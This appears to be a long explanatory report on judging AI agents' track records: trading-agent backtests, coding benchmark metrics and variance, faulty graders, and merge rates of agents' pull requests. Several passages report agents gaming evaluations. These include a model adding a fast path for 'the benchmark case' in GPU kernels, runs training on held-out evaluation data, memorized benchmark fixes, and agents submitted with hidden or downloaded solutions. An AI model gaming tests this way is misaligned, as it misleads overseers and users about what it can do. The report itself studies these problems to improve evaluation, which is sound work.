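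It is better still to use an asset list that existed at the time, as FINSABER does. Some developers choose assets using data from the test period or later. Xu and colleagues note that each of FinCon's stocks needed more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, which favors companies that stayed in the news. The CryptoTrade paper, which covers cryptocurrency trading, justifies its choice of coins with market values from June 2024, although its main tests cover 2023.

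### Market and style exposure

An agent that owns stocks gains when the market rises, even if it picks them at random. It may also gain from leaning toward a style, such as fast-growing companies, in a year when that style does well. A regression on daily returns separates these exposures from alpha:

$$r_t - f_t = \alpha + \beta_M M_t + \beta_S S_t + \beta_G G_t + \beta_W W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

| Symbol | Meaning in rta-bench-1 |
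|---|---|
| r, f | The agent's return and the return on Treasury bills |
| M | Market: S&P 500 fund minus Treasury bills |
| S | Size: small companies minus the S&P 500 fund |
| G | Growth: Nasdaq 100 minus the S&P 500 fund |
| W | Momentum: the third of the stock list with the strongest recent returns minus the weakest third |
| β | The agent's exposure to each factor |
| α | Alpha, the average return that the exposures don't explain |
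| ε | The random remainder |

Suppose an agent beats Treasury bills by 14 points in a year when the market beats them by 15 points and growth stocks beat the market by 8. If the agent's market exposure is 0.8 and its growth exposure is 0.25, those exposures account for 0.8 × 15 + 0.25 × 8 = 14 points. Its alpha is zero, and its owner could have earned the same return with index funds.

Wang ran six models from four companies through rta-bench-1, for 91 runs in all. The table shows average returns from the blind runs.

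| | Blind runs per period | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
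| All 56 stocks, held equally | | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models beat the market in 2022, and an advertisement could truthfully say so, but they did it by keeping, on average, more than half their money in cash. Their timing in 2020 was poor. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Selection also explains part of the trend-following rule's lead, since it was the best of five simple rules in both 2020 and 2026, and it traded the same hindsight list.

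None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. That alone is weak evidence, because a single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7 points a year and would have had to reach about 14 points to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts. An agent that gained 7 points from its market exposure and lost 2 through its stock picks would score 7/9, or 78%.

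Wang also compared the agents' 9,101 trades with random ones, made by swapping each stock for another from the same sector on the same day. If the agents had no skill, their runs would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and they ranked at the 54th. Removing the headlines lowered the agents' total return by 0.3 points, and giving them another company's headlines lowered it by 2.2 points, but the intervals for both changes included zero.

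Two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 points apart on average, even though they differed only in the random seed, which sets a run's random choices. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run per model can't establish a ranking.

Prompts can change an agent's exposure in ways that look like better trading. In a pilot with three models, four risk rules in the prompt raised returns by 7.3 points on average, mostly by changing how much stock the agents held and when. In a second study, with GPT-5.6 Luna alone, the same four rules lowered returns by 7.5 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

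Wang tested mostly small and mid-size models, which made one call per decision and had no tools or long-term memory. The results don't settle what the strongest models could do, or what an agent could do with private data or a faster news feed.

### Unpaid costs

Commissions are only part of the cost of a trade. The buyer usually pays slightly more than the seller receives, large orders push the price in the wrong direction, and short sellers pay to borrow shares. In rta-bench-1, the cost of each purchase or sale in basis points is

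$$c = 5 + \frac{g}{10} + 10{,}000\,\sigma\sqrt{q}$$

where g is the size of the overnight price change in basis points, σ is the stock's daily volatility and q is the order's share of average daily trading volume. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 0.01% of the day's volume adds 2 basis points through the last term. An order for 1% of the volume adds 20. A strategy that works with $10,000 may therefore fail with $10 million.

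One quick test of a track record is to multiply the assumed trading costs and check whether the strategy is still profitable. In Wang's second study, buying before every earnings announcement earned 18.1 basis points per trade after costs of 5 basis points to buy and 5 to sell. Tripling those costs turned the profit into a loss of 1.9 basis points. The strategy breaks even at about 14 basis points each way.

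In *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), Xu and colleagues reran TradingAgents, one of the best-known trading agents, on five stocks for a year. Costs roughly halved its Sharpe ratio, from 0.43 to 0.22, but with only one year of data neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Both are far below the ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 in the agent's original three-month test, although the stocks and dates also differed.

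Running an agent also costs money for model calls. If the calls cost $20 per trading day, they add up to about $5,000 a year, which is half of a $10,000 account but only 0.5% of a $1 million one.

### What published studies document

Xu and colleagues checked how well 18 studies of trading agents dealt with each of six threats to their results, which makes 108 judgments. Twenty didn't apply, for example because a paper only proposed a design. The results for the other 88 follow.

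| Threat | Studies it applied to | Fully documented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and trades | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection of configurations, and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Different market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The last row is uncertain because the paper's text says that only four studies met the standard on market periods. No study met it on any of the other five. For timing, for example, a study had to report when each type of input became available and how each signal led to a trade.

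Xu and colleagues warn that their judgments describe reporting and don't measure bias. The table therefore shows how many claims a reader can't check, without establishing how many are wrong. A developer may have charged realistic costs without mentioning them, and a fully documented backtest can still contain a coding error.

A larger review by Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern in 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025. Only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, and two papers (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias. The papers covered many uses besides trading, so some may have had little reason to discuss either bias.

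### JPMorgan's simulated investors

In July 2026, JPMorgan strategists led by Thomas Salopek reported that eight AI agents had beaten a traditional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds in historical simulations. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests* reports that all eight also beat the bank's own rules-based model. The agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to sort market conditions into four types, such as stagflation, and shifted money between stocks and bonds accordingly. 李's *AI基金经理更厉害？* reports that the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over 20 years, with lower volatility.

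The biggest problem is that the agents may have relied on memory, because the models were trained long after most of the test period. An agent that moves between stocks and bonds needs to recall only a few dates. A lead of 0.7 points a year adds up to 14 points over 20 years, ignoring compounding. In 2008, large US stocks lost about 37% while US bonds gained about 5%, a gap of 42 points. Moving a third of the portfolio from stocks to bonds for that year alone would have produced the whole lead. *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had essentially cheated.

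The lead is also small enough to be luck. Suppose the yearly gap between stock and bond returns has a standard deviation of 17 points, and an agent's stock allocation typically differs from the 60/40 portfolio's by 20 points. Its yearly lead would then have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and an average lead of 0.7 over 20 years would have a t-statistic of only 0.9. The best of eight independent agents with no skill would lead by about 1.1 points a year on average. JPMorgan's agents probably made similar choices, which reduces that figure but also makes eight wins over the same 20 years closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

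Lower volatility may simply reflect a smaller holding of stocks. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes another team of agents that allocates money between asset classes. Their portfolio had a smaller peak-to-trough loss than a 60/40 benchmark, but the paper calls the difference largely mechanical because the agents held only 44.9% in stocks. It also says the system can't be cleanly backtested. 中财网's *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's agents all beat the 60/40 portfolio after adjusting for risk, which is a better comparison. Comparing each agent with a fixed mix that has the same average share of stocks would be better still, because it would show whether the agent's shifts between assets added anything.

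JPMorgan's strategists claimed little more than the simulations support. They warned investors not to accept in-sample results uncritically or treat them as proof that AI can consistently beat the market. Running the agents again on blinded economic data would be an easy next step, though a model might still recognize a crash as severe as 2008 from the numbers alone.

### The best evidence of skill

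The most convincing evidence for trading skill concerns separate parts of the job, such as reading news, rather than whole accounts. ChronoGPT-Instruct is a series of models, one for each year, trained only on text available by then so that they couldn't remember later events. Ren and colleagues report that a strategy using these models to buy some stocks and sell others short had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models with no such restriction. Dividing 0.95 by each of these suggests that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was real. The true share could be higher, because the unrestricted models may also have been better at reading news.

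Lopez-Lira and Tang, whom Wang cites, found that ChatGPT's scores for headlines from after its training cutoff predicted later price drift, especially for small companies, which rta-bench-1 doesn't cover. Among Wang's 56 large stocks, GPT-5.6 Luna's headline ratings also slightly predicted the next day's returns (a rank correlation of 0.021, t = 2.5). But the best-rated stocks changed so often that a trading cost of 2.7 basis points each way would have cancelled the gain, and rta-bench-1 charges at least 5.

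Some evidence also suggests that stronger models build better portfolios. In *OpenPM* (2026), five models received identical research on the same stocks and decided how much of each to hold. After costs, GPT-5 beat an equal split in 14 of 18 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 11 and GPT-4o-mini in 4. If the cases were independent, a model with no skill would win 14 or more about 1.5% of the time, or 7.7% after a Bonferroni correction for five models. The cases overlap, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. But when the research came from DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GPT-5, no model beat the equal split in the portfolios with the largest pool of stocks.

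Koijen and Levy (2026) found in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* that optimized agents could outperform traditional machine learning at explaining price movements. Explaining a price move doesn't require predicting it in time to trade, so this is evidence of skill at reading rather than investing. The two fleets that Barton and colleagues recorded also show no sign of a trading edge.

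Agents do seem good at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its share in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. *The Alpha Illusion*, as summarized in harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, recommends a division of labor that fits this result. Language models would extract information from news and company filings, separate quantitative models would make the forecasts, and other modules would handle risk and place the trades. Developers could then test each part on its own.

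## Judge coding benchmark scores by how many attempts they allow

A developer can give a coding agent the same bug a hundred times, whereas nobody can rerun the stock market of 2026. This makes coding agents easier to measure than trading agents, but it also gives the developer many attempts to choose from. A benchmark score therefore means little until the reader knows how many attempts the agent had at each task and who chose the one that counted.

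### Three measures of success

Suppose an agent solves a task 70% of the time, and its attempts are independent.

| Measure | Usual name | Result with five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | pass@1 | 70% |
| Success at least once in k attempts | pass@k | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% |
| Success on all k attempts | pass^k | 0.7⁵ = 17% |

In practice nobody knows the true rate for each task, so testers have to estimate these measures from repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard estimators. If an agent attempts a task m times, with s successes and f failures, the estimates for that task are

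$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{f}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k of the m attempts. The agent's benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all the tasks. If an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 attempts, 20 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contain only failures and 4 contain only successes. For k = 3, the estimated chance is therefore 83% for at least one success and 3% for three successes.

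A simpler method is to cube the observed rate of 0.4, which gives 6% for three out of three. It is biased upward because raising a rate to a power exaggerates a lucky result more than it shrinks an unlucky one. The bias grows with k. A task that an agent passed 19 times out of 20 contributes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, to the estimate of success on all 20, although the agent has already failed it once.

### When each measure is fair

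Counting a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds is fair when a reliable checker, such as a proof-checking program, picks out the correct attempt. Ordinary software tests are less reliable, and retries give wrong solutions more chances to pass them.

Suppose an agent writes a correct fix 30% of the time, and the project's tests accept every correct fix and 20% of the wrong ones. With five attempts, the chance of at least one correct fix is 83%. But a user who takes the first fix that passes the tests gets a correct one only 64% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. To reach the advertised 83%, the user would need a checker that never accepts a wrong fix.

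Choosing among attempts does improve results when done with some care. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the results on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.715, and the agents' versions typically scored about 0.74. Using a separate set of flights to choose the best of three attempts added another 0.008.

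The researchers threw out rule-breaking runs before choosing among the rest. This was essential because 10 of the 312 runs in their main study broke the rules, mostly by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. Someone who drew 20 runs at random from the 312 and kept the highest scorer would have picked one of those seven about 37% of the time.

Success on all k attempts is a suitable measure for unattended work, where an agent handles the same kind of request repeatedly and nobody catches its mistakes. Success on a single attempt is the right measure when each task comes up once and the user accepts whatever the agent delivers.

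### What an average hides

Few coding benchmarks repeat each task often enough to measure reliability well, but a benchmark of office and customer-service tasks does. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes its 507 tasks. In one, a simulated customer wants a quiet hotel room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. It passes only if the database ends up in the right state, so an agent that says it added the request but didn't will fail.

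Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4 had the best average, passing 65.36% of attempts. It passed 128 tasks (25.25%) on all 20 attempts and never passed 45 others.

GPT-5.4's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Of the 507 tasks, it passed 128 on all 20 attempts and never passed 45. If it had a 65.36% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts at a given task only 0.02% of the time. It would probably not have a perfect record on any task, and it would almost certainly pass every task at least once. Its success rate on the other tasks was about 61%.

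Coding agents show the same pattern. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of bugs on one attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If the agent had been equally likely to solve every bug, it would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times.

The Thinkingbox paper, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, adds newer models.

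| Model | One attempt | At least once in 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same when allowed one attempt, but Opus 5 succeeds on every attempt at nearly twice as many tasks. Kimi-K3 is the best of the four at solving a task eventually, but it is also the least consistent at repeating that success. A company that could identify the tasks an agent always gets right, and assign it only those, would do better with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.4, despite Astra's lower average.

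The last column of the table counts tasks with 20 passes out of 20. The paper's figures for this measure are higher for most models (30.6% for GPT-5.4, for example) because Li, Ko and colleagues used the simpler, biased method. They chose it because the standard estimator gives zero for every task with even one failure, which makes it hard to tell weak models apart. Their 47.53% for Opus 5 is exactly 241 of 507 tasks, so they seem to have mixed the two methods, which makes Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.4 look smaller than it is.

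Long streaks are also very sensitive to faults unrelated to the agent. If 2% of attempts fail because of a network error, a perfect agent will pass all 20 attempts on only 67% of tasks. Thinkingbox counts such errors as failures. It also uses a language model to simulate customers, and the model sometimes makes things up. Two AI judges flagged 10.4% of the customers' replies to GPT-5.4 as unsupported and 1.7% of the replies to Opus 5, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flags. Some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency may therefore come from the simulated customers.

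Twenty successes in a row don't prove that an agent is safe to run unsupervised. An agent that fails 14% of its attempts would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### How much identical runs differ

Most published coding scores come from a single run of each task. To find out how much such scores vary, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They paired each model with two scaffolds (programs that control what a model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops) and two settings for the randomness of its output. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

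The best and worst of ten identical runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Setting the randomness to zero didn't help, because small differences in how the hardware schedules and rounds its calculations still change an occasional word, and the runs diverge from there.

A typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points. If two equally good agents each have one run, one of them will lead by 2 points or more about a third of the time. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of runs needed per agent is about

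$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. A 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference about 36.

The noise is worse on a single task because no other tasks average it out. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the flight-delay task. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

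An average score can also be stable while results on individual tasks vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a mid-range model on 32 coding scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, but half the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

It isn't clear whether better models will be more consistent from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the stronger of two agents was more consistent. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that larger models vary more, and suggests this is because they have more ways to solve a problem. In the Thinkingbox results, GPT-5.6-sol passes fewer tasks on all 20 attempts than the older GPT-5.4, while Opus 5 passes far more than the older Opus 4.6.

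An agent's score also depends on the memory and processing power of the computer that runs the test. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The score was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits at the recommended level. Up to three times that level, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score was within the noise. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that would otherwise have run out of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

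### Where extra trials hide

A single published score can follow many trials. The scaffold is often the most important choice. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the bugs with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% with the operator's scaffold and 66.3% with Google's own.

A gain from a better scaffold, unlike one from luck, is real, and anyone who uses that scaffold will get it. But differences between scaffolds make scores a poor guide to which model is better, so SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard on which every model uses the same minimal scaffold.

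Retries can happen inside an agent. SWE-bench's operators accept systems that write several solutions, review them and submit one. This still counts as one attempt, provided that the system chooses without seeing the grader's results, though it may cost several times as much to run. If the developer uses those results to choose which solution to submit, the score measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds.

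Rerunning only the failures has a similar effect. Suppose an agent passes each task half the time. If its developer reruns each failed task once and keeps the second result, the score rises from 50% to 75%.

Leaving tasks out can also change a score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own computers. This rule is reasonable because it doesn't depend on any agent's results. But an agent that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80% on the full set and between 79.3% and 82.6% on 484 tasks, depending on which 16 are missing. A developer who chose the 16 after seeing the results could claim the higher figure.

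These choices multiply, so running four equally good scaffolds three times each gives 12 scores. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.4 points too high. The corrections for multiple trials therefore apply here too.

### Speed-ups that don't last

Selecting attempts by a score the agent can see can inflate the result by more than a few lucky points, because the agent can write code to fit the score. Gallego (2026) tested this in *Gaming Without an Attacker* with GPU kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics chips. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) each tried to speed up kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. After each attempt, the model saw its kernel's speed and accuracy in a few test configurations, and an automated loop kept the kernel only if it beat the best so far. Gallego then tested the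 winning kernel on a configuration held back from the search.

The search produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the original in the visible configurations. Sixteen of them (30%) did not keep a gain that large in the held-out configuration. Of those 16, ten ran slower than the original, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong answers.

In one task, every visible configuration had a parameter d set to 2. Opus 4.7 added a fast path for that value, which it described as "the benchmark case", and the kernel ran 8.1 times as fast as the original. But in the held-out configuration, where d was 3, it ran 10% slower. Nobody had asked the model to game the test, but the loop rewarded speed only in the configurations it measured.

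Gallego judged two of the 16 failures behind the 30% figure harmless, because the held-out configuration was already running at the hardware's limit and no kernel could have improved it. However, four kernels counted as successes contained special code for the held-out configuration, which the task descriptions had accidentally revealed. Counting those two as successes and those four as failures would give 18 failures out of 53, or 34%. When Gallego removed the leaked details and repeated the affected tasks, the special code disappeared, but the overall share of kernels that passed stayed about the same. The other wins were often impressive, and on one task the models' kernels ran 4.8 to 27 times as fast as the original even in the held-out configuration.

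A kernel that is faster in every configuration may still not make the whole system much faster. *FastKernels* (2026) measured AI-written kernels inside complete systems for running AI models. Speed-ups of up to 6.6 times for a kernel shrank to at most 1.25 times for the whole system, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Some of the shrinkage occurs because a kernel accounts for only part of the running time. If that part is 24%, making the kernel 6.6 times as fast makes the whole system only about 1.25 times as fast.

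### Graders that miscount

Every measure in this section depends on which attempts the grader counts as successes. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite the 2025 paper behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for benchmark builders. The paper found that faults in tasks or scoring can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An error that size could make a true success rate of 20% appear as 40% or as zero.

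OpenAI found errors in both directions when it audited SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned, such as a function name, and so failed correct fixes. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3. But 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, so an agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%.

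An agent can score above that ceiling if it remembers fixes or task details. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce some original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the task didn't mention but the software's release notes did. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

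The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation to use it. An automated review counted 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers counted 249. In eight months, the best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if the top model solved every sound task, at least 56 of its passes must have come from broken ones, using the lower count. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, since some of the faulty tests were too lenient.

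Faulty graders can change agents' scores without changing their ranking much. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). Comparing scores from before and after such a fix would therefore be a much bigger mistake than comparing two agents on the same faulty version. Even a perfect grader would only show that the code passes its tests, not that a project's maintainers would accept it.

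### The main benchmarks and their rules

By late 2026, evaluators had moved away from several of the best-known coding benchmarks. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and the evaluation company Vals AI has archived it. Vals AI has also stopped running new models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the top three scores were within 2 points of each other.

| Benchmark | Known faults | Leading score |
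|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 82 of 500 tasks | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 200 to 249 of 731 tasks | 80.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fixes the 28 faulty tasks of version 2.0 | 87.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Operator later fixed 19 tasks and removed 8 | 34.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the operator's results |

On version 3.0, Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, 0.6 points away from GPT-5.6 Sol. With about 270 attempts by each model, that gap is far too small to show that either model is better.

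The next version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, gives agents eight hours for every task, so they rarely run out of time. Users can now tell from the version number what to do with old scores. A change in the first number means agents must run again, a change in the second means only the grading must be redone, and a change in the third leaves old results valid.

The operators have also tightened their rules after catching cheats. According to Terminal-Bench, one company hid encrypted solutions inside its agent, and another uploaded the grader's tests with its agent, which the company said was an accident. A third company's agent downloaded solutions from the internet. Terminal-Bench removed the first two entries and set the third's affected results to zero. It now requires a full log of every successful attempt, and an AI judge checks the logs for cheating. This should catch false successes, but it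 won't find correct solutions that the grader wrongly failed.

Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, the guide for Terminal-Bench 2.1, requires at least five attempts per task, complete results, and standard limits on time and computing resources. Submitted runs become public once they are accepted for review. SWE-bench asks for each proposed fix and the agent's reasoning logs, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*.

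Five attempts per task are enough to estimate all three measures for k up to 5, so a reader can calculate reliability from the public results even when the leaderboard shows only an average. Harbor's rules still allow selection, because a submitter can combine several batches of runs, including reruns of failed tasks, and chooses which batches to attach. The listed requirements don't include reporting how many configurations the submitter tried beforehand or the scores of the batches left out.

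## Judge coding agents' records on real software projects

Benchmarks score coding agents with automated tests, but on a real project people decide whether to accept the code. They usually decide through a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code on a site such as GitHub. Automated checks run, and other developers can comment on the edited lines. Someone with permission then merges the change or closes the request without merging it. An agent's merge rate is the share of its pull requests that are merged.

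### From task to merged code

Failures can drop out of the record at every step between the task and the finished code.

| Step | What can go missing |
|---|---|
| A user chooses a task | Tasks the user never tries because the agent seems likely to fail |
| The agent works on it | Crashed runs, and attempts the user discards or restarts |
| Someone opens a pull request | Requests that don't show that an agent wrote the code |
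| Reviewers look at it | Requests that nobody ever resolves, and mistakes that a person repairs |
| Someone merges it | Flaws that an independent reviewer would have caught |
| The project keeps developing | Later rewrites, bug fixes and reversals |

Products differ most at the second and third steps. GitHub Copilot opens a draft pull request without waiting for approval, so its failures are public. OpenAI's Codex opens a pull request only after the user has approved the work. LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a live tracker of agents' pull requests, warns that this difference heavily influences merge rates. lukehoban, who works on GitHub's coding agents and so has a stake in the comparison, makes the same point in *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance*.

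Suppose users give an agent 100 tasks, privately abandon 50 of the attempts and open pull requests for the other 50, of which 45 are merged. The public merge rate is 90%, but only 45% of the tasks led to merged code. If the same agent came in a product that immediately opened a public pull request for every task, its merge rate would be 45%. A better agent that got 60 of 100 tasks merged, with every attempt public, would have a merge rate of 60% and still look worse than the first agent at 90%.

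Some abandoned attempts may have been fine, because users also change their minds. But outsiders can't see how many tasks users assigned, so they can't even calculate the limits they could if they knew how many runs were missing.

### The same agents, different merge rates

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of agents' GitHub pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced in *AIDev* (2026). *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that the dataset held 932,791 pull requests from five agents by August 2025, 87% of them from Codex.

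Researchers have calculated merge rates from different parts of this dataset. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used nearly all requests to projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), including requests still open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used only closed requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) used only requests with a human comment, in projects with at least 500 stars.

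Three other sources cover later dates. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a larger release of AIDev that runs to October 2025, and counts open pull requests as unmerged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers closed pull requests to Python projects up to November 2025. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) is a snapshot from June 2026.

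| Source | Requests counted | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor | Copilot | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran | Open and closed (average over task types) | 83% | 66% | 67% | 45% | 55% |
| Pinna and colleagues | Closed, with outside review or comment | 77.9% | 71.9% | 74.5% | 68.0% | 61.6% |
| Peralta and colleagues | Closed, with human comment | 71.0% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
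| Yu and colleagues | Open and closed | 82.9% | 65.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Closed, Python only | 90.0% | 75.8% | 53.8% | 69.4% | 37.8% |
| LogicStar | Closed | 93.4% | 87.3% | 83.7% | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| LogicStar | Open and closed | 86.6% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Amplifying | Settled requests | 87.1% | 91.5% | 66.4% | 80.5% | 61.3% |

Devin's rate nearly doubles from its lowest row to its highest. Cursor is level with Codex in one row and last in another.

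Requiring a comment affects Codex most, because 98.2% of its requests to popular projects had none. Pinna and colleagues' sample includes 9% of Codex's requests to those projects but 44% of Copilot's. Codex leads Copilot by 38 points across all requests and by 10 points in their sample. Part of that drop comes from leaving out open requests, which were more common for Copilot.

LogicStar reasonably leaves out open requests because they have neither succeeded nor failed. But about a third of Cursor's requests were still open, and counting them as unmerged moves Cursor from third place to last. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) shows the same problem with bug fixes. Copilot and Devin were almost tied, at 42.4% and 42.9%, when open requests were included, but Copilot led 54.2% to 44.3% when they were left out. A fairer rule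 is to give every request the same amount of time, such as seven days, and measure the share merged by then.

Drafts can distort comparisons too. Yu and colleagues compared requests with and without a line in their commits (saved sets of edits) crediting a co-author. Across all agents, projects merged 55.6% of requests with the line and 77.5% of those without it. But half of the requests came from Codex, which had a high merge rate and almost never used the line. With Codex excluded, the merge rate was 23.7 percentage points higher for requests with the line. Much of that gap came from Copilot, whose requests without the line were mostly drafts with a single commit. Among Copilot requests with several commits, the gap disappeared. PR Arena, a tracker that Willison describes, accounts for drafts by reporting one success rate for all requests and another for those marked ready.

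Merge rates also depend on the mix of tasks and the dates covered. In the sample used by Pinna and colleagues, projects merged 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automated checks. Devin's merge rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, and most of the other agents appeared only near the end of that period. Devin trailed Copilot by 6 points overall, but the two tied at 68.0% over the 11 weeks that included all five agents.

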